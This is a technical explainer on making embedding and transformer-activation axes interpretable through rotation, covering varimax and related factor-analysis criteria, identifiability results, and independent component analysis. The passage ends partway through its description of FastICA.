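# Rotating Embeddings and Transformer Activations with Varimax and Independent Component Analysis

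## Why the axes of an embedding are arbitrary

A word embedding is a fixed vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, that represents one word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from the contexts in which words occur in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. In transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, each layer computes a related kind of vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). This vector, called an activation or hidden state, depends on the preceding text as well as on the token.

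These vectors carry a lot of information about meaning, but very little of it can be read from the individual numbers. *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) lists the five words with the highest values on a randomly chosen coordinate of a 300-dimensional embedding as "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic". Since about 2010, and mostly since 2017, researchers have rotated the space to find coordinates that are easier to interpret. One family of rules for choosing the rotation, varimax and its relatives, comes from factor analysis, which psychologists developed to find the abilities behind test scores. Independent component analysis (ICA) comes from signal processing. Much recent work on transformers instead uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation from a few directions in a long list.

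Rotation is a reasonable thing to try because the axes that training happens to deliver have, in most of these spaces, no special standing.

### What a rotation changes

The vectors of n words form the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns. Park and colleagues used n = 306,491 and d = 300. For a transformer, each row is the activation vector of one token in one text, at one chosen layer.

A rotation multiplies X on the right by a d × d orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one for which QQᵀ is the identity. (Strictly, this admits mirror images as well.) In general every entry of X changes. The table of dot products between rows stays as it was:

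(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product, 0.8, is also the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.14, 0.99). The first word's value on the second axis was zero and now equals its value on the first, while the second word has lost most of its value on the first axis. Yet their dot product, 0.71 × 0.14 + 0.71 × 0.99, is still 0.8, up to rounding. Similarity scores and nearest-neighbour searches use only such cosines, so they give the same results for X and XQ, even though the values in the individual columns are different.

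### Why training leaves the axes free

Word2vec and its relatives learn two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. These vectors form the rows of two matrices, W and C. Zobnin (2017) points out in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* that the training objective usually depends only on the dot products between word and context vectors, which are the entries of WCᵀ. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W with WS and C with C(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, since WSS⁻¹Cᵀ = WCᵀ. The objective therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, and the coordinates of any one of them depend on the random starting point and other chance details of the training run.

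*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) works out how much freedom there is in choosing S for word2vec, GloVe and the older latent semantic analysis. With d = 300, S has 90,000 free parameters. Rotations account for 44,850 of them and overall scale for one more, and none of these affects a cosine. The remaining 45,149 stretch or shear the space, which leaves the training objective unchanged but alters which words count as similar. Carrington and colleagues worry that some published differences between embedding methods reflect only which of the equivalent solutions a program happened to return. They also show that forcing the word coordinates to be uncorrelated and equal in scale, much as whitening does in ICA, leaves only the rotations.

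*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) illustrates the same freedom with a proposition. Given any d words whose vectors are linearly independent, and any d linearly independent vectors to replace them, there is an embedding that assigns the new vectors to those words and fits every possible dataset as well as the original.

Factor analysts met the rotational part of this problem decades earlier. Their model explains a person's scores on p test items as weighted sums of a few hidden factors, plus noise. The weights, or loadings, form a matrix Λ with one row per item and one column per factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the model predicts that the covariance matrix of the items is ΛΛᵀ plus a diagonal noise term. Replacing Λ with the rotated matrix ΛQ doesn't change this prediction, because ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor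 Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace the dispute over rotation back to Charles Spearman and to a 1956 proof by Anderson and Rubin that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi's version of the usual objection to such factors, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Psychologists still rotated their factors, aiming for what Thurstone called simple structure, in which each item loads on few factors and each factor on few items. Park and colleagues applied this practice to language by treating words as items and coordinates as factors, so X takes the place of Λ.

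That proof depends on the Gaussian assumption. Rohe and Zeng's reply relies on Maxwell's theorem that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian is unchanged by rotation. If the underlying factors have some other distribution, the shape of the data can reveal their directions even though the goodness of fit does not. The axes are therefore arbitrary in the sense that training does not determine them, but the cloud of vectors may still have natural axes.

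### Where a network has preferred axes

In some parts of a neural network, the coordinate axes are not arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a privileged basis, where something in the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinate axes, from a non-privileged one, where nothing does. A privileged basis usually comes from a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately, most commonly ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The order of the two operations matters, so a rotation after a ReLU can't generally undo one just before it.

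*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides direct evidence of this effect on activations. Its experiments used small autoencoders with purpose-built activation functions, whose special directions the experimenters could turn away from the standard axes or change in number. The learned representations aligned with these special directions. Alignment is only a tendency, however. Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress that many neurons in a privileged basis respond to unrelated things, which they attribute partly to superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

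Word embeddings and the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer keeps for each token, are their two examples of representations without privileged axes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from the stream through a matrix and adds its result back through another matrix. The nonlinear steps take place inside the layers, after the reading matrix. One can therefore rotate the stream, fold the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it and the same rotation into every matrix that writes to it, and obtain a model that behaves identically. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, states that the same rotation must run through the embeddings, all layers and the output matrix. The symmetry is then exact for models that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size,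 because rotation does not change that size. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain after normalising. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts these gains as a source of preferred axes, though one can multiply them into the next matrix before rotating.

In theory the axes are arbitrary, but in practice a few residual-stream coordinates behave oddly. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced values above 6 in absolute size. If features pointed in random directions, the values within one token's vector should look roughly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of zero. (Excess kurtosis is the fourth moment of a standardised variable minus 3; it is large when most values lie near zero and a few are extreme.) The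 measured excess kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it almost exactly to zero.

The three researchers then tested possible causes of the heavy tails one at a time. The tails remained when they replaced the standard normalisation with a version unaffected by rotation. Rotating the finished model's matrices changed its loss by less than the difference between two random seeds, so rounding error was an unlikely cause. They also trained models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. These learned just as well, and their residual streams showed no heavy tails. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm. It scales the update of each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. The researchers did not firmly conclude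 that Adam was the cause. A later LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, added the missing comparison with plain stochastic gradient descent. A 12-million-parameter model trained that way developed no privileged basis in its residual stream.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives the algebra behind this. If a loss depends on two matrices only through UVᵀ, gradient descent started from a rotated pair (UQ, VQ) follows a rotated copy of the path it would take from (U, V). Adam squares gradients entry by entry, and squaring does not commute with rotation, so its path depends on the axes. Singh tested this on attention heads, which use their query and key weights only through a product. Two copies of a transformer that initially differed only by a rotation inside each head did not diverge under gradient descent, but under Adam they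 diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products were 56% apart.

Residual-stream axes are therefore not completely arbitrary, because Adam affects them, but this effect does not give models a shared set of readable coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with a 512-dimensional stream, by fitting the orthogonal matrix that best maps one model's activations onto another's. The fitted matrices were an average distance of 31.99 from the identity, compared with 32.00 for random rotations, and were no closer than random rotations to a reordering of the coordinates. Coordinate 17 of one model, for example, does not correspond to coordinate 17, or any other single coordinate, of another. Two unrelated clouds of points would also yield a random-looking matrix, so this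 result is evidence only about the axes, not about how much the models otherwise have in common.

### Why principal components are not enough

The obvious way to replace arbitrary axes is principal component analysis (PCA). After subtracting the mean of each column, PCA chooses the direction along which the data vary most as its first axis. Each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The axes are the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Keeping all d axes just rotates X, while keeping only the first k gives the best k-dimensional approximation to it.

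However, variance is a poor guide to meaning. Suppose a dataset has four points at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The natural axes pass through the points, but the variance is 4.5 along the horizontal, the vertical and the diagonal alike, so PCA has no basis for choosing between these directions. A similar problem occurs in real data. Rohe and Zeng ran PCA on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of 102,660 words each one contained, and plotted the leading components against each other. The articles formed long streaks out from the centre, which showed that PCA had found a useful subspace, but the streaks ran at an angle to the principal axes.

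Zobnin, however, found that the first principal components of several Russian embeddings were quite readable. One grouped foreign words, separated by language, and another grouped fairy-tale characters. When he trained the same model twice, the leading components also shared many of their top words across the two runs. Later components had nearly equal variances, so the data hardly determine their axes, as in the four-point example.

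### Measuring whether an axis means something

Researchers need a more rigorous way to compare sets of axes than glancing at word lists, and most use the word intrusion test. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for topic models, which are programs that sort a collection of texts into themes. A judge sees a theme's most probable words shuffled together with one word that does not belong, and has to find it, which is easy if the top words share a meaning.

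For embeddings, Park and colleagues take the five words with the highest values on an axis. The intruder is a word from the lower half of that axis that ranks in the top 10% on some other axis, which excludes words that don't rank high on any axis. In their example, the top words are "daughter", "wife", "sister", "mother" and "son", and the intruder is "bigram". *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) uses the same selection rule.

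Human judges are expensive when there are 300 axes and a dozen methods to compare, so many experiments substitute the distance ratio, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2016. For an axis a, let IntraDist(a) be the average distance between pairs of its top words, and InterDist(a) the average distance from the intruder to each top word. In the form given in *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023), the score is the mean over all d axes:

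DR = (1/d) Σₐ InterDist(a) / IntraDist(a)

Suppose an axis has three top words at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from one another, and an intruder at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 from them. The averages are 0.3 and 0.9, so the ratio is 3. A ratio near 1 means the intruder is about as far from the top words as they are from each other. Scores from different papers are not always comparable, since Park and colleagues measure cosine distance and *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* uses Euclidean distance.

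A rotation does not change the distances between words, so it can change the ratio only by changing which words rank highest on each axis and which can serve as intruders. The ratio is therefore a fair way to compare rotations of a single embedding. It is a weaker basis for comparing different embeddings, because the distances are computed from the same vectors that are being evaluated. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, object that such scores may not match human judgement. An embedding that wrongly placed unrelated words close together could score well.

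A weakness of Zobnin's own measure of interpretability is that, under it, a rotation can only move interpretability from some axes to others. The measure sums, over all pairs of words, the product of their values on an axis and their similarity, and he proved that the total over all axes is the same after any rotation. This result does not apply to the distance ratio, which depends only on a handful of words at the end of each axis, so a rotation can raise the average ratio.

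A third option is to use a language model as the judge. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, gave GPT-3.5 four top words and an intruder and asked which word did not fit. They asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and the results agreed with those from their human annotators.

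## Varimax and related criteria: how the rotation is chosen

Louis Thurstone described good axes mainly by where the zeros in a table of loadings should fall. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, lists Thurstone's five rules for a table with m factors. Every row should have at least one zero, and every column at least m. For each pair of columns, several rows should have a zero in one column but not in the other, several should have zeros in both (if there are four or more factors), and only a few should have non-zero entries in both. In a scatter plot of two such columns, most points lie near the origin or along one of the axes. The strictest case, perfect simple structure, allows each row at most one non-zero entry.

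Early factor analysts rotated by hand, which took weeks or months, and their expectations about the tests could influence the result. To automate rotation, they had to express simplicity as a single number, the rotation criterion. Finding the axes then becomes the optimisation problem of finding the orthogonal matrix with the best score.

If words are the items and dimensions are the factors, perfect simple structure would assign each word to a single axis, which is unrealistic. Thurstone's looser rules would allow a word like "queen" to have large values on an axis for royalty and an axis for women, as long as most of its other values were close to zero.

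### The varimax formula

Let p be the number of words, m the number of dimensions, and λᵢⱼ the value of word i on axis j after rotation. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, maximises

v = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ² )² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared entries in column j. It is large when a few words have large values, positive or negative, and the rest are near zero.

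Take four words whose natural coordinates are (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1), and suppose we are given axes at 45° to the natural ones. The coordinates are then (1.41, 1.41), (0.71, 0.71), (−1.41, 1.41) and (−0.71, 0.71). In both columns the squared entries are 2, 0.5, 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 0.5625, so v = 1.125. Turning the axes back gives squared entries of 4, 1, 0 and 0 in the first column and 0, 0, 4 and 1 in the second. The mean of each column is still 1.25, but the variance rises to 2.6875 and v to 5.375.

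At an angle θ from the natural axes, the criterion for these four words is v = 3.25 + 2.125 cos 4θ. The worst angle is therefore 45°, which is also where PCA puts the axes. This is because the points vary most along the diagonal from (2, 0) to (0, 2) once we subtract the column means.

The formula has equal maxima at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° because swapping two columns, or reversing the sign of one, doesn't change v. With m axes there are 2ᵐ × m! equally good answers, or eight in this example. The order of the axes is a matter of convention. Rohe and Zeng choose each sign so that the component's longer tail is positive.

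Long vectors have a disproportionate influence on v, since doubling a vector's length multiplies the fourth powers of its entries by sixteen. Kaiser recommended scaling every row to length 1 before the rotation and restoring the lengths afterwards, and R's varimax function does this by default. Browne warns that in small samples this scaling gives more weight to items whose loadings are unstable.

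### The Crawford-Ferguson family

Varimax improved on an earlier criterion, quartimax, which several researchers had arrived at independently in 1953 and 1954. Quartimax simply maximises the sum of all the fourth powers. Crawford and Ferguson (1970), in *A General Rotation Criterion and Its Use in Orthogonal Rotation*, showed that both belong to one family, whose members minimise

f = (1 − κ) R + κ C

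Here R measures row complexity. It is the sum of the products of every pair of squared entries in the same row, counting each pair in both orders, and is zero when every word has at most one non-zero value. C is the same sum for pairs in the same column, and is zero when every axis has at most one word with a non-zero value. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between R and C. In the four-word example, R is 17 and C is 33 at 45°, compared with 0 and 16 on the natural axes.

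Let S be the sum of all the λᵢⱼ⁴, and let V be the sum of the squared column totals of the λᵢⱼ². Then C = V − S, and R is the sum of the squared row totals minus S. Each row total is the squared length of a word's vector, which rotation doesn't change, so minimising f is the same as maximising S − κV. This quantity is p times the varimax criterion v when κ = 1/p, and it is the quartimax criterion when κ = 0.

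Park and colleagues used four members of the family, with p = 306,491 and m = 300:

| Criterion | κ | κ for this embedding | Share of f due to C if all entries were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Varimax | 1/p | 0.0000033 | 1/300 |
| Parsimax | (m − 1)/(p + m − 2) | 0.00097 | 1/2 |
| Factor parsimony | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tiny values of κ for varimax and parsimax are a little misleading, because C has far more terms than R when there are many more words than dimensions. Parsimax's κ exactly offsets this difference, but varimax's κ is too small to do so, which leaves varimax close to quartimax in 300 dimensions.

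Column complexity is included because R doesn't depend on which column holds a row's large entry, so a rotation can keep R low by putting many large entries in one column. Crawford and Ferguson demonstrated this on a well-known set of 24 psychological tests with four factors. Quartimax put more than half of the explained variance on the first factor, and none of the 24 loadings on that factor was below 0.20. Varimax and parsimax spread the variance much more evenly. Factor parsimony tends to do the opposite of quartimax, spreading variance over however many factors the analyst has chosen to rotate. Crawford and Ferguson therefore recommended parsimax when the number of factors is well established and varimax when it isn't. The dimension of an embedding is a setting that somebody picked, so Crawford and Ferguson's advice would favour varimax.

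More recent evidence is more favorable to quartimax. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) started with a table of nine items and three factors that had a perfect simple structure, then added random noise to its entries step by step. It used computer algebra to find every point where the gradient of each criterion vanishes, including the true maximum. Quartimax produced more near-zero entries than varimax. Some of the other stationary points, including some that were not local maxima, also gave simpler tables than the varimax maximum. Quartimax also had the most near-zero loadings in the 1970 comparison, but they were unevenly distributed. The 2025 study started with three equal clusters of items, which left little chance for a general factor to appear.

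The choice of κ stops mattering in one important case. If the columns are orthogonal and equally long, as they are after whitening, rotation leaves the column totals unchanged, so V is constant and only S counts. *SIMPCA* (2019) proves that all the orthogonal criteria in the family then give the same answer. (On whitened data they also coincide with a form of ICA.)

The criteria also agree whenever a perfect simple structure exists. That structure maximises all of them, and if the columns are linearly independent it is the only maximum, apart from sign and order. Fukasaku and colleagues prove that such a structure exists exactly when the rows fall into at most m groups, with rows parallel to others in their group and at right angles to those in other groups. The four words above meet this condition. Tables that satisfy only Thurstone's looser rules have no guarantee that the criteria will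 find their structure, and the best-known counterexample is Thurstone's own. He took three measurements of thirty imaginary boxes and computed 26 variables from them, only three of which depended on a single measurement. Browne reports that varimax fails to recover the known structure, and attributes this to the large share of variables that load on several factors. Many words probably load on several factors too.

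### Letting the axes lean

Thurstone preferred oblique rotation, which doesn't require the axes to be at right angles, because real abilities tend to be correlated. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) describes the difference in terms of the factors' covariance matrix, which must be the identity in an orthogonal rotation but only needs ones on its diagonal in an oblique one. With 300 dimensions, an oblique rotation lets 44,850 correlations vary that an orthogonal rotation fixes at zero.

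Unlike an orthogonal rotation, an oblique rotation changes the cosines between vectors. Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. No orthogonal rotation can put each word on its own axis, but an oblique rotation can, giving the coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each word then has only one nonzero coordinate, but the dot product of the two rows falls from 0.5 to 0. The two factors now have a correlation of 0.5, which anyone computing similarities from the new coordinates has to include to recover the original values.

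Oblique rotation can also cause factor collapse, in which the correlation between two factors moves towards 1 during the search until they are effectively the same factor. The Crawford-Ferguson version of varimax is safer for oblique rotation because it cannot collapse in this way, unlike Kaiser's original formula. The two versions are equivalent for orthogonal rotations.

### Searching for the best rotation

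With 300 dimensions nobody can try every angle, and software improves the rotation in small steps instead. Park and colleagues used gradient projection, a method that Jennrich (2001), in *A simple general procedure for orthogonal rotation*, developed for arbitrary criteria. A typical version repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of f, which gives the direction in which f rises fastest as the entries of the rotation matrix change.
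2. Move the matrix a distance α the opposite way. The result is usually no longer orthogonal.
3. Replace it with the nearest orthogonal matrix. If the singular value decomposition of the moved matrix is UDVᵀ, this is UVᵀ.
4. Check whether f has fallen enough. If not, halve α and repeat from step 2.

*Computer code for the general gradient projection rotation algorithms* applies this method to an easier, 20-variable version of the box problem, in which nine variables load almost entirely on one factor. The quartimax criterion rose from 10.72 to 14.20 in five iterations, and the program stopped after fifteen. For oblique rotation, step 3 rescales the columns to length 1 instead. In *A Simple General Method for Oblique Rotation*, Jennrich (2002) proved that every step of that version lowers f until the gradient, measured within the allowed set of matrices, is zero. His simplified orthogonal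 algorithm is not guaranteed to reach such a point, but it did in all his examples.

A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a good rotation either. In the four-word example the gradient is zero at 45°, so a search that started exactly at the PCA axes would stay at the worst rotation, while one that started slightly to one side would reach the best. Real data rarely produce such an exact alignment, but the criterion can still have several local optima, so Browne repeated his rotations from 20 random starting points. The manual of the standard R software, *Package {GPArotation}*, by Bernaards, Jennrich and Gilbert, lists a separate guide to local optima.

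Fukasaku and colleagues compared that package's solutions with the exact optima. The solutions were very close, with slightly larger gaps for varimax than for the other criteria, and most of the problems they tested had a single maximum. However, their exact method took up to tens of minutes for nine items and three factors, so it is of little help in checking the rotation of a 300-dimensional embedding.

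### When varimax finds the true factors

Varimax returns axes for any table, including a table of random numbers. Rohe and Zeng worked out when these axes are the factors that generated the data, as opposed to a merely tidy arrangement of it. They assume a data table A, such as one with a row for each article and a column for each word, whose expected value is

E(A) = ZBYᵀ

Z holds each article's scores on m hidden factors, Y holds the words' scores on m factors of their own, and the m × m matrix B connects the two sets. The actual entries of A may be very noisy, and most of them may be zero. Rohe and Zeng first show that running PCA on the centred expected table, with each component scaled to the same variance, gives a centred and whitened version of Z multiplied by an unknown rotation. PCA therefore finds the right subspace and preserves the shape of the cloud of points, but the rotation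 still has to be found.

Varimax finds it if the factors are independent of each other and each has heavier tails than a Gaussian, that is, positive excess kurtosis. To see why, suppose the factors z₁, …, zₘ have mean 0, variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis e. A candidate axis combines them with weights a₁, …, aₘ whose squares add up to 1. A calculation in Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, gives the fourth moment along this axis:

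E[(a₁z₁ + … + aₘzₘ)⁴] = 3 + e (a₁⁴ + … + aₘ⁴)

On whitened data, varimax maximises the sum of these fourth moments over all the axes. The bracket equals 1 when the axis coincides with a single factor and is smaller for any mixture. With e = 3, the fourth moment is 6 for an axis that coincides with a factor and 4.5 for one halfway between two factors. The sum is therefore highest when every axis coincides with a factor.

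For Gaussian factors, e is 0 and the fourth moment is 3 in every direction. Rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, so no other criterion could find the true axes either. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) points out that two Gaussian factors are enough to make the axes unidentifiable. If e is negative, the true axes have the lowest total, so varimax rotates away from them.

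A factor with enough of Thurstone's zeros meets this condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any factor with a finite fourth moment that is zero for more than five-sixths of the items, but not all of them, has positive excess kurtosis, so an analyst who checks a rotated table for zeros is also checking for heavy tails. For factors that are either present or absent, the condition holds if fewer than about 21% of the items have the factor, or more than about 79%. A property like "names a country" would easily meet it, but one shared by half the vocabulary would not. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) later uses the same condition to find the axes one at a time. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) proposes varimax for evaluating language models, with test questions as the items, because each question should draw on only a few capabilities.

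Independence is less plausible for language, where a word that scores high on an axis for politics is presumably more likely than average to score high on one for countries. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* interprets the matrix B as implicitly allowing correlated factors, but the recovery theorem still assumes independent scores within each row of Z. Rohe and Zeng make an exception for data in which every item belongs to exactly one cluster, as in the four-word example. The scores there can't be independent, because a non-zero score on one axis forces a zero on the other, but varimax still recovers the clusters if the analyst skips the centring step.

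The theorem also assumes whitened components, but Park and colleagues rotated their trained word vectors without whitening them. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) narrows this gap with a version of the theorem that allows factors of unequal variance but keeps the other two conditions.

Even when all the conditions hold, varimax needs enough data. Han and Zhang prove that the number of items has to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of factors, and that slightly faster growth is sufficient. With too few items, varimax can overfit by pointing axes at individual items instead of factors. A vector of m standardised scores has a length of about √m, so an item's score on an axis pointed at it is about √m, and the fourth power of that score is about m². Averaged over p items, this raises the fourth moment along the axis to roughly 3 + m²/p,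 which exceeds the 3 + e along a true axis if p is too small. For 300 dimensions m² is 90,000, which is less than the 306,491 words in Park and colleagues' vocabulary, but the margin isn't large and the theorem doesn't specify its constants. Tails that are only slightly heavy may require even more data. Rohe and Zeng had a similar problem with their newspaper articles even before rotating, when a few articles dominated 12 of the first 50 principal components, and they discarded those components.

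Varimax can also be used to test whether a dataset has preferred axes. Zhao and colleagues apply a separate random rotation to each row, which keeps the lengths of the vectors but destroys any directions they share, and compare the best varimax value before and after. They tried this on CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in one space. Images of pure noise gave a p-value of 0.81, so there was no sign of preferred axes, while ordinary photographs gave strong evidence of them. But a positive result doesn't mean that varimax will find the right axes. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples of structured data is an equal mixture of two round Gaussian clusters, with centres one standard deviation either side of zero. The excess kurtosis along the line between the centres is −0.5, so on whitened data varimax would rotate away from the one axis that separates the clusters.

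## Independent component analysis: rotating towards non-Gaussian axes

Rohe and Zeng needed factors that are independent and heavy-tailed. Independent component analysis (ICA) makes similar assumptions, but it grew out of the signal-processing problem of separating mixed signals. For example, two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, with weights that depend on the speakers' unknown distances from it. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone.

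Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe a real case in which some of the signal sources were known. A volunteer blinked, moved his eyes and clenched his teeth while 122 sensors recorded the magnetic field around his head. A digital watch was placed a metre away. ICA returned separate components for the biting muscles, the eye movements, the blinks, the heartbeat and the watch.

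### The model and what it can identify

ICA treats each measured vector x as a mixture of hidden sources:

x = As

For a word embedding, x is one word's vector, written as a column, and s lists that word's values on d sources. The d × d mixing matrix A is the same for every word. Each column of A is the direction in which one source moves the vector, and x is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by the word's value on the corresponding source. We know only x, but if we can find A, we can compute the sources as s = A⁻¹x.

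The model assumes that the sources are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. This is stronger than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of two variables that take the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. Their correlation is zero, but when the first variable is 1, the second must be 0. PCA removes correlations but can leave other kinds of dependence. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presented ICA as an extension of PCA that looks for the linear transformation that minimizes statistical dependence of any kind between the components.

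Comon also proved that this search can recover the mixing matrix A from the distribution of x, except for the order, sign and scale of its columns, if A is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian. According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, the proof uses the Darmois-Skitovitch theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian. Mixing non-Gaussian sources therefore always leaves some dependence between the mixtures. A single Gaussian source can still be identified because there is no other Gaussian source to confuse it with.

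The scale of each source is arbitrary because doubling a source and halving its column of A gives the same x, so by convention every source has variance 1. These conditions are looser than those for varimax, which needs every factor to have heavy tails. But they do require that the number of sources not exceed the number of measurements, as *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) points out.

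### Centring and whitening

Before looking for the sources, ICA programs subtract the mean of each coordinate and then whiten the data. Whitening is a linear change that gives every direction variance 1 and removes all correlations. If the covariance matrix is EDEᵀ, with the principal axes in the columns of E and the variances along them on the diagonal of D, the whitened vector is

x̃ = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

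This formula rotates the data onto their principal axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the data back. The last step is optional because any rotation of whitened data is still white. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* omits it and starts from the rescaled principal components.

After whitening, only a rotation remains to be found. The whitened data are a mixture Ãs of the same sources, with a new mixing matrix Ã. The sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the covariance of the mixture is ÃÃᵀ. Whitening makes this covariance the identity, so Ã must be orthogonal, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate this with two uniformly distributed sources, whose joint scatter plot is a filled square. Mixing shears the square into a parallelogram, and whitening turns it back into a square, but tilted by an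 unknown angle.

Whitening stretches a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 by a factor of 100, along with any noise in it. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest discarding the directions with the smallest variances at this stage, which often reduces noise and makes overfitting less likely.

### Why mixtures look more Gaussian than sources

ICA finds the unknown angle from the shape of the distribution along each axis, because variances and correlations are now the same in every direction and can't determine it. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent variables tends towards a Gaussian distribution, and even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either variable alone. An axis that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that follows a single source.

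Excess kurtosis, the fourth moment minus 3 for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, is a simple measure of non-Gaussianity. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for heavy tails and usually negative for flat or two-humped distributions. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) notes that statisticians also use kurtosis to look for clusters in data. This works because two well-separated humps of similar size make excess kurtosis strongly negative.

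Suppose each of two independent sources is zero 90% of the time and otherwise equals √10 or −√10 with equal probability. The variance is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the fourth moment is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so each source has an excess kurtosis of 7. Now take the axis halfway between them, y = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which also has variance 1. It takes these values:

| What the sources do | Value of y | Probability |
|---|---|---|
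| Both are zero, or they cancel | 0 | 0.815 |
| Exactly one is non-zero | ±2.24 | 0.18 |
| Both are non-zero, with the same sign | ±4.47 | 0.005 |

The mixture's fourth moment is 0.18 × 25 + 0.005 × 400 = 6.5, so its excess kurtosis is 3.5, half that of each source. The mixture is zero less often than either source, and its typical non-zero value is smaller.

The fourth-moment formula in Han and Zhang's discussion of varimax gives an equal mixture of m such sources an excess kurtosis of 7/m. This is 0.7 for ten sources and 0.02 for 300, and the mixture of 300 would be hard to tell from a Gaussian. Most random axes in a high-dimensional space would look close to Gaussian even if every source were extremely heavy-tailed.

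A more general argument for maximising non-Gaussianity uses negentropy instead of kurtosis. Negentropy is the amount by which a variable's entropy falls short of that of a Gaussian with the same variance. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, for uncorrelated components with variance 1, the mutual information between the components (a measure of their total dependence) equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. The least Gaussian set of axes is therefore also the least dependent one. This holds even if the data contain no independent sources. ICA then still returns the least Gaussian axes, but they don't estimate any underlying sources.

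### FastICA and its contrast functions

Negentropy is difficult to estimate because it depends on the whole distribution. FastICA, the most common ICA program, instead averages a simple function G over the data and compares the result with the average for a Gaussian. G is called the contrast function. With g for the derivative of G and g′ for the derivative of g, FastICA finds one axis from whitened data as follows:

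1. Choose a random direction w of length 1.
2. Replace w with E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)] w, where E is the average over the data.
3. Rescale w to length 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until w stops changing direction.

The update is an approximate form of Newton's method. At the best direction, the vector E[x g(wᵀx)] must be parallel to w, since otherwise rotating w slightly would improve the contrast.

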